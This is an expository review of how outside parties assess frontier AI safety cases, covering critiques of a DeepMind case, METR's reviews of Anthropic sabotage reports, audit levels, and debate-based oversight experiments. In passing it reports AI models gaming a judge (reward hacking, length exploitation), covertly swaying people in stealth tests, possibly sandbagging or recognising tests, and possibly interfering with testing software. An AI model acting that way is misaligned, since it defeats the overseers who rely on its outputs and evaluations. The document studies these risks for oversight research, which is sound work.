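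The fourth part applies most widely. The reviewers say that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. No AI developer could meet that standard with the methods DeepMind used, so this part is an objection to approving any high-risk AI system on behavioural tests alone. The reviewers also fault DeepMind for offering no "proof" that the model wasn't underperforming. That asks too much, and it would be more useful to ask what DeepMind did to make underperformance less likely.

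The reviewers are inconsistent about two of the stealth tests. One appendix treats them as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim, and another treats them as weak evidence against it. DeepMind's results may explain the second view, because in one of these tests models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time. In a game where both sides have commitment stores, DeepMind could have demanded that the reviewers resolve the inconsistency.

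The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who can shut the model down. AI systems can also work faster than people and produce more than anyone can check, and many copies may share the same fault. Reviewers get tired, ignore frequent alarms and come to trust a system that usually works. Several of these points develop doubts that DeepMind itself had raised.

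The third counter-case is that tests of a product aren't enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The results may not apply to the next update. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it. Commercial pressure may lead the company to weaken its oversight, and its staff may lack the training or safety culture to notice problems. DeepMind could answer much of this with documents about its procedures, so this counter-case is probably the easiest to resolve in a real exchange.

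The team drew diagrams of two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. DeepMind therefore can't respond to each element of those arguments, as the reviewers could with DeepMind's argument.

### Twenty defeaters and no reply

An appendix lists 20 defeaters and attaches each to the element it attacks. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including that it had few human scores to compare with the model's and that those scores were noisy. An eleventh, that the pass mark was arbitrary, is close to something DeepMind wrote. The new ones include the oversized top claim, the lack of evidence about oversight, and tests that left out the tools and software around the model.

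The case had ten open doubts before anyone outside DeepMind reviewed it. DeepMind wrote that the doubts were important but it expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual doubts, but found no estimate of the risks or explanation of why the risks were acceptable.

Both SARM and Assurance 2.0 would have required DeepMind to deal with all 20 defeaters, but DeepMind hadn't agreed to either set of rules. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as "a first response to a published safety case". They report no reply from DeepMind, so readers can't tell from the paper which objections it would concede and which it could refute.

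The reviewers found serious gaps very early. They think that a closer exchange with DeepMind would have let them reject the case at that point and ask for the missing risk analysis and system model before spending more time on it. Instead they spent part of their four person-months building substitutes. Modelling the system still helped them understand it better, and working separately first protected them from adopting DeepMind's assumptions or each other's. They leave open whether a company in a hurry to release a product would wait for several rounds of this length.

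*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) in a sense continues the discussion of DeepMind's case, though DeepMind took no part. It describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines and reuses DeepMind's case as part of its own. In developing the company's argument, the researchers withdraw the warrant about oversight inherited from DeepMind's case. A concession might look like this, but the researchers were arguing both sides.

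### METR's exchanges with Anthropic

Anthropic's reports assess sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and a chat channel where METR could question staff.

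METR began with a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. It then asked for details on five subjects, including the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Reviewers can look there for signs of bad intentions, but training that penalises such signs may teach the model to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

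That exchange included every move missing from the DeepMind review. METR questioned a statement, and Anthropic withdrew it and changed the argument. A reviewer who had only the published report might never have known to question the statement.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Later that spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered another Anthropic report's section on the danger that AI could automate research.

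| | 2025 sabotage report | 2026 sabotage report | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of review to final version | 20 August to 28 October | 11 February to 4 March | 6 March to 27 April |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list | From 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3, with some new ones added | 6 minor and 2 significant issues removed | 1 minor and 1 significant issue removed |
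| Issues left | 9 minor, 3 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate |

METR calls an issue significant if it creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. It found no issues serious enough to overturn the main conclusion of any of the three reports.

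Some issues disappeared or became less serious when Anthropic answered a question. When METR asked for more information about a scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power, Anthropic said that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those, and it provided further results. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

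Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't soon replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them thought it could, but five had at first given other answers. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Through further correspondence for its next review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It concluded that Anthropic's summary wasn't accurate and dropped the issue only because it expected a correction.

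METR also saw the wording of the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an answer from someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have counted as evidence of safety. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that their answers were a main input to deciding which risk level applied. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this partly on its own tests and on months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

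So METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A review that reported only whether outside reviewers agreed would leave this out. Evidence from public use also can't support the initial decision to release a model, because it doesn't exist yet. METR's March review depends on such evidence too, since METR says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

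Most of the remaining disagreements could not be settled from the files. In 2025, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that the model recognised its alignment tests as tests. In 2026, this was METR's main disagreement with the report on Opus 4.6, and it recommended experiments to find out how often the model recognises tests and how this changes its behaviour. METR was also unsatisfied with the evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Correspondence can fix an unclear sentence within days, but experiments take longer, and the whole March exchange lasted about three weeks.

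METR published two versions of that review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, and listed the issues it had removed. METR (2026) recommends reading the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it. The two versions and the list show which objections changed the argument, as SARM's separate record does. But where METR marks an issue as resolved by private correspondence, readers sometimes learn only that Anthropic gave a satisfactory explanation.

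METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in the effective computing power that went into the newer models. It wanted to check the 2025 checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. The only change it required was that METR rephrase one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove confidential details but not block a review. If a company can suppress critical reviews, the ones readers see will be more favorable than the average.

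### Levels of assurance and access

"An independent organisation reviewed our safety case" could describe any of these reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an outside audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
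| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The DeepMind review wouldn't count as an audit in this sense, because Brundage and colleagues require access to non-public information. METR's reviews seem closest to AAL-1. METR saw a lot of confidential material, but much of it was Anthropic's own answers, and the reviews were about the risk from particular models. An AAL-1 audit can find weak reasoning and honest errors, as METR's reviews did, but it would be much less reliable if the company lied.

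Three of the proposal's authors work for METR and others work for organisations that could also sell or carry out audits, so they have a stake in the idea. They do address the opposite conflict, where an auditor depends on the company it audits. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and look for alternatives to being paid by the company. They would let companies correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions, which is hard to reconcile with a general veto over publication.

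Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, such as trade secrets and security details. One solution from other industries is to show the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Barrett and colleagues ask a developer who withholds evidence to say publicly that it exists and what it contributes to the argument, and to show it to trusted reviewers if possible. Ideally, those reviewers could run their own tests and read records of what the model did. If the developer can't allow this, it should at least provide sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were operating.

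Anthropic's sabotage reports follow part of this advice. Each redaction is visible in the public text, and METR judged whether the stated reason was honest, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the drawbacks for the public, and whether the hidden text affected any of its disagreements. In the 2026 report, it found all five redactions reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one.

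Brundage and colleagues warn that even a good audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and they want audits to expire when those conditions are no longer met. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest.

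Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company over a long period, could notice such changes sooner than a reviewer who receives a finished report. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors are a step toward this arrangement. An embedded evaluator could have asked about the Anthropic survey before anyone filled it in, when the answer options would have been easy to improve. But access to the company doesn't entitle an evaluator to a reply, so the agreement would also have to say which questions the company must answer, by when, and what happens to a release if it doesn't.

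## Judging a claim without seeing the evidence

An outside reviewer often has to judge a safety claim without seeing all the evidence behind it. The reviewer can still learn something from what the developer chooses to reveal, and may learn more if a second well-informed party argues against the claim.

### What silence reveals

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about sellers who know more than buyers. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality at no cost, and buyers know this. Buyers should then assume that a seller who stays silent has the worst product, so every seller with a better one has a reason to prove its quality.

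Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally likely. The developer can either publish the true score or stay silent, and wants the highest possible rating from the reviewer. The reviewer rates a silent developer at the average of the scores they think silent developers are hiding.

| Scores that the reviewer thinks developers hide | Rating for silence | Scores worth publishing |
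|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Each row follows from the one above. Once developers with a 4 or 5 publish, silence suggests a lower score, so a developer with a 3 publishes too, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a 1 has no reason to publish, and the reviewer can infer that score from the silence. The reviewer can therefore conclude that the result was bad, whereas a burden of proof would let them conclude only that the claim is unsupported.

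In 1985, Ronald Dye pointed out that buyers may not know whether the seller has any information. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the developer never ran the test, and that it can't prove this. An untested system would score 3 on average. If developers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the chance of silence is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the average score behind it is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

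A developer with a result of 3 still gains by publishing, but one with a 2 does better by staying silent. Results 1 and 2 stay hidden because the reviewer can't tell a developer with a bad result from one with no result.

A reviewer can remove this excuse by requiring developers to register each test before they run it. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to say publicly when they are withholding evidence, which would help for the same reason. The reviewer can also refuse to approve any system without a published score of at least 4. A developer that published no score would then fail whether it had hidden a bad result or never run the test, which seems right for a system that could do serious harm.

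Publishing test results can also harm a developer by revealing training methods to competitors or showing attackers which safeguards are weak. Suppose that in the first example, where every developer has a score, this harm is as bad for the developer as losing 1.2 points of the reviewer's rating. If everyone is silent, the reviewer rates each developer 3, so only a developer with a 5 gains by publishing (5 − 1.2 = 3.8). The rating for silence then falls to 2.5, so a developer with a 4 publishes too (4 − 1.2 = 2.8). That lowers the rating for silence to 2, but a developer with a 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 stay hidden.

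A more sceptical reviewer could do better in this example. Suppose the reviewer assumes from the start that only developers with a 1 or 2 stay silent. Silent developers then receive 1.5, a developer with a 3 publishes, and the assumption turns out to be correct. So it may help if reviewers announce in advance how they will interpret missing results.

How suspicious a reviewer should be of missing evidence also depends on how risky or burdensome it would be to share. A developer has an innocent reason to withhold instructions for getting past a safeguard, but less reason to withhold the number of tests that the safeguard failed. Confidential reviews like METR's make sharing less risky, so unexplained gaps are more suspicious. DeepMind's lack of a published reply to its six outside reviewers is weak evidence about whether it had good answers, because replying would have taken staff time and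 DeepMind hadn't agreed to do it.

Even true results can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. A developer that runs the test twice, with independent results, and publishes only the better score will report 3.8 on average instead of 3. The reviewer therefore needs to know both the score and how many times the developer ran the test.

### Choosing which arguments to reveal

A developer also has to choose which arguments to make. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) studies debates in which each side has private information and decides how much of it to use. In one example, a murder case, the prosecutor says investigators found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect replies that someone had stolen it. The prosecutor then says only the suspect was near the scene at the time. The suspect answers that he was at facility A. But nobody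 can enter the facility without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his story about the theft.

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) uses two small games to show that neither revealing everything nor revealing as little as possible is always the best strategy. Both players know that a, d and f are true, but each has private rules of inference. The rule "a → b" means that a is normally a reason to believe b. The proposer wants to establish b, and fails if an equally good argument for "not b" remains unrefuted.

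| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's private rules | a → b; d → c; c → b | a → b; d → not c |
| Challenger's private rules | c → e; e and f → not b | f → c; c and d → not b |
| Proposer uses only a → b | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |
| Proposer uses every rule | Proposer loses | Proposer wins |

In the first game, the proposer's extra argument establishes c, which the challenger needs for the counterargument. Something similar could happen in a safety review. Suppose a developer argues that a model wouldn't help attackers because it failed 40 intrusion tests, then adds that they trained the model to refuse requests to help with attacks. The challenger can now reply that the failures may have been refusals, which wouldn't show that the model lacks the skill.

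In the second game, the proposer needs the extra rule to block an objection. The challenger might cite a public report that the testing software often crashes, while the developer has private logs showing that it ran properly. Without the rule, a developer who kept those logs secret would lose even though the software had worked.

A reviewer who reads a short argument can't tell whether the developer had nothing to add or left out something damaging. But the reviewer can ask directly for information that would matter, such as whether the developer trained the model to refuse the tasks in the test.

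As their main result in the 2018 paper, Governatori and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any selection of a player's private rules would make that player's side succeed at the current turn. A computer can quickly check whether a given selection works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a working selection in every case. Trying them all one by one soon becomes impractical, since 30 private rules allow more than a billion selections.

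This result gives a reviewer little protection. It concerns the hardest cases as the number of rules grows, but a developer with one damaging log can see the advantage of leaving it out without comparing many selections. The problem also covers only the arguments that are public at that turn, so a player who solves it still doesn't know what the opponent will reveal next.

Full disclosure protects the reviewer much better. If both players know all the facts and rules, each can calculate whether the claim follows from them, and the game ends after one move.

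The 2021 survey also considers corrupt players. If the suspect had bribed the prosecutor not to say that the suspect was the only person near the scene, he would not have needed to mention facility A, and his lie about the card would not have been exposed. A safety reviewer who hoped for more work from the developer could likewise skip the one question that would force a damaging answer. The transcript might look normal, so someone other than the developer should check which questions the reviewer left out. Governatori and colleagues discuss audits as one way to limit such corruption.

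### Debate between AI systems

The prosecutor caught the suspect only because the prosecutor knew the entry rules at facility A. AI debate is meant to provide an opponent with enough knowledge to catch this sort of mistake, even if the judge lacks it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The central hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

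Irving and colleagues support the idea with a comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Their judge has only polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. With only a written proof, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

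A board game shows why a dialogue can be easier to judge than a written proof. Suppose someone claims that the first player can force a win in 80 moves. A written proof might have to cover every possible series of replies, which is about a trillion if the opponent has two options at each of 40 turns. But if two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to check 80 moves and see who won.

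In a debate, the opponent attacks one step of an argument, the proposer defends it, and the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about a large software change. It ends with a disagreement about which version of a library the company is using, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code. This would suit confidential evidence, since the judge might need to see only the disputed item.

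The complexity result applies to perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected score even with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this version requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For the software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

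Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which ones. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These are large gains, but it is harder for a debater to make up a pixel than to make a false statement.

### The experiments of 2024

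*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Each judge saw the question, both answers and three rounds of argument, but not the story. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

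Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

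AI judges that could read the story were correct about 92% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. A skilled debater arguing for the wrong answer faced an equally skilled opponent, whereas a skilled consultant doing so faced only the judge. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, it was usually because the judge hadn't drawn out the important quotations.

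Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge concentrate on whatever is unclear. Questions could still help in a safety review, where the challenger may not know enough to ask them on the judge's behalf.

The quotations mattered a great deal. In another test, AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, and did best when they saw quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

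In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried debate on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it is more useful to compare debate with a judge who answers without help. When the article was hidden, debate improved on the unaided judge's results for every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage. So in 2024, debate mainly helped judges get information withheld from them, and there was much less evidence that it helped them follow arguments beyond their own ability.

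Kenton and colleagues also suspected that consultancy was too weak a baseline, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. They therefore looked separately at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. A single consultant convinced the judge as easily when that answer was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. A safety reviewer should usually accept that tradeoff, because approving a dangerous system tends to be worse than delaying a safe one.

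### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have clarified when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. All three models could see the problem and the solution.

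Debate raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

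Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions and from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference. Formal dialogue games mostly concern what happens after the first objection, so this is some evidence that their later rounds add less than expected. But a judge reviewing a program or a logic puzzle has everything needed to test an objection immediately, whereas in METR's exchange with Anthropic, the later rounds brought out evidence that wasn't in the original report.

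Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in four kinds of game. At a given difference in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the difference grew.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using debate to train models instead of just questioning them, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Also training it to criticise solutions kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct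 answers.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. The researchers think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Safety reviewers have a similar reason to be wary of very long challenges.

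In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when judges already hold an opinion. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. About half began with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between two statements, and those in the debate condition then read a debate and chose again.

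Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement is statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better, possibly because they were trained and were given verified quotations.

The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges that had no prior belief imposed on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which suggests that debate can talk a judge out of correct answers even when it is often right to begin with.

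Carro and colleagues also tried panels of human judges. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting judges discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). A review panel might therefore benefit from recording each member's verdict before any discussion.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

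In the debates that Irving and colleagues imagined, the honest side wins by finding the flawed step in the other side's argument. Sometimes the honest side can't find it, even though both sides know the argument contains a mistake. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with an example about prime numbers.

Alice claims that a certain number, hundreds of digits long, is prime. In fact it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice argues as follows:

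1. She divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. Bob has to choose a range to dispute.
3. Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. They continue until only one possible factor is left, and the judge checks it.

At least one of Alice's initial claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor. If only one range is wrong each time, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly three times in a row. He will almost certainly follow a branch where Alice is telling the truth, and the judge will then decide in her favour.

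Arguments of this kind arose in Barnes's own experiments, and they could also arise in a safety case. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. A challenger who examines any one step will probably find nothing wrong with it, yet the argument is more likely than not to contain an error.

A game that makes the challenger identify a specific false step would favour the developer here. SARM is less strict because a reviewer can ask "why" about the top claim, but the developer can reply with the same 1,000 steps. The rules need to let the challenger object that the argument depends on too many uncertain steps.

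### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a game that allows this sort of objection. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she doesn't.

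In the simplest case, one of ten claims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Her score depends on the size of the error, so she gains very little by hiding flaws.

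This raises the opposite danger, that Bob could defeat a sound argument just by doubting everything. The game protects an honest prover only under two assumptions:

- **Provability:** Alice can correctly answer every question that her argument breaks down into.
- **Stability:** Small doubts about the individual claims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion.

The stability assumption is that the argument is ρ-stable. This means that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

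For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this. If a randomly chosen quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly fail. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

An argument that needs every one of its claims to be true is more fragile. If it has 1,000 claims, each could have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong even though one of them is certain to be, so ρ is 1,000. Likewise, the seven-part argument that an AI developer would take its system offline within a week has a ρ of 7, because the chances of error in its seven parts can add up. Safety cases contain many arguments like this, which suggests that the method would suit them better if developers offered several independent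 lines of support.

If both assumptions hold, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With a ρ of 7 and a depth of 3, this is 1/2,401, which is a small margin to detect. Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average score with limited extra computing, whether or not stability and provability hold. The computing he needs grows very quickly with the number of claims at each level, so the researchers assume that this number is small.

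The protocol rejects a true claim if the only available arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the game provides no way to distinguish such arguments from false ones. A developer with a safe system might disagree, but could look for a more stable argument.

An earlier definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects. The theorem assumes that people judge the final small questions correctly. It doesn't show that real models will learn to play well, or that people can divide a claim such as "this system is safe enough to release" into questions that anyone can settle.

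### How well the experiments match a safety review

The experiments resemble a safety review in some ways, but several of the conditions that helped the judges are missing from real reviews.

| Condition | In the experiments | In a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't see the evidence | Yes, in the reading tasks with a hidden text | Often |
| Both sides know the evidence | Yes, in the same tasks | Rarely, because the developer knows much more |
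| Someone knows the right answer | Yes, the researchers | No, and it may stay unknown after release |
| The judge can check quotations | Yes, in the same tasks | Only if the reviewer can compare them with the original records |
| The material is short | Usually one story, article or problem | No, it may include thousands of test records |

Researchers can count how often a judge is right when they already know the correct answers. They can't do this for a safety review while the system's safety is still in dispute. A panel could practise on old safety cases whose faults have since been found, but a panel that does well on those might not do as well on a new kind of system.

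A quotation can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a developer quotes a log in which a model refused a dangerous request, but the model agreed to the same request in the next 20 logs. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the log, but that check won't reveal the other 20. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the other debater had read the whole story and could quote the missing part. An outside challenger who has seen only what the developer selected can't do this.

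Most outside reviews of AI safety cases are therefore closer to consultancy than to debate, because one party has the evidence and the other asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, and notes that judges in human consultancies often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, who, unlike the consultants, don't argue for a false claim half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions published criticism of using consultancy as a benchmark when the consultant can't choose its own answer.

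In OpenAI's internal procedure, an employee writes a dissent and senior leaders decide. This could come closer to a debate if the dissenter could read everything the training team can. An outside challenger could have the same access under a confidentiality agreement. The two sides would then argue before a judge who hadn't seen the files, and either side could show the judge any passage from them. The developer would have to trust one more person with its secrets, but the judge would see only the passages in dispute.

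## Language models as challengers and reviewers

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Questioning every step of such a case takes skilled people a long time, so researchers have tried giving parts of the work to language models. These tasks are narrower than those in the debate experiments, where models argued in front of a weaker judge. They include listing doubts, criticising a finished argument, estimating probabilities and looking for contradictions.

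### Generating doubts

In 2024, Viger and colleagues asked GPT-4 for defeaters to nine fragments of two industrial assurance cases. One case covers a car's adaptive cruise control and has 317 nodes. The other covers the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and has 506 nodes. They tried three kinds of prompt, which used background information, generic doubts and context-specific challenges.

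GPT-4 produced 75 defeaters for the cruise control and 97 for CERN. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), who reused the data in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, give the total as 172 in one place and 171 in another. Each defeater was supposed to have three parts: the flaw, its location in the argument and why it matters. Two reviewers independently scored each part 0 (missing or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Two shortened examples show how the scoring worked.

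| Defeater | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruise control:** Nobody has analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine learning system, so its failures may be hard to predict. | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **CERN:** The argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect beam loss, and that system could fail. | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both doubts are sensible. But GPT-4 didn't name the claim that the first one attacks, so an engineer would have to work out where to attach it.

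The reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of items on which two people agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
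| CERN | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

For the cruise control, the two reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave a 2 most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Kappa tends to be low when one score dominates, but 56% agreement is still low for a three-value scale.

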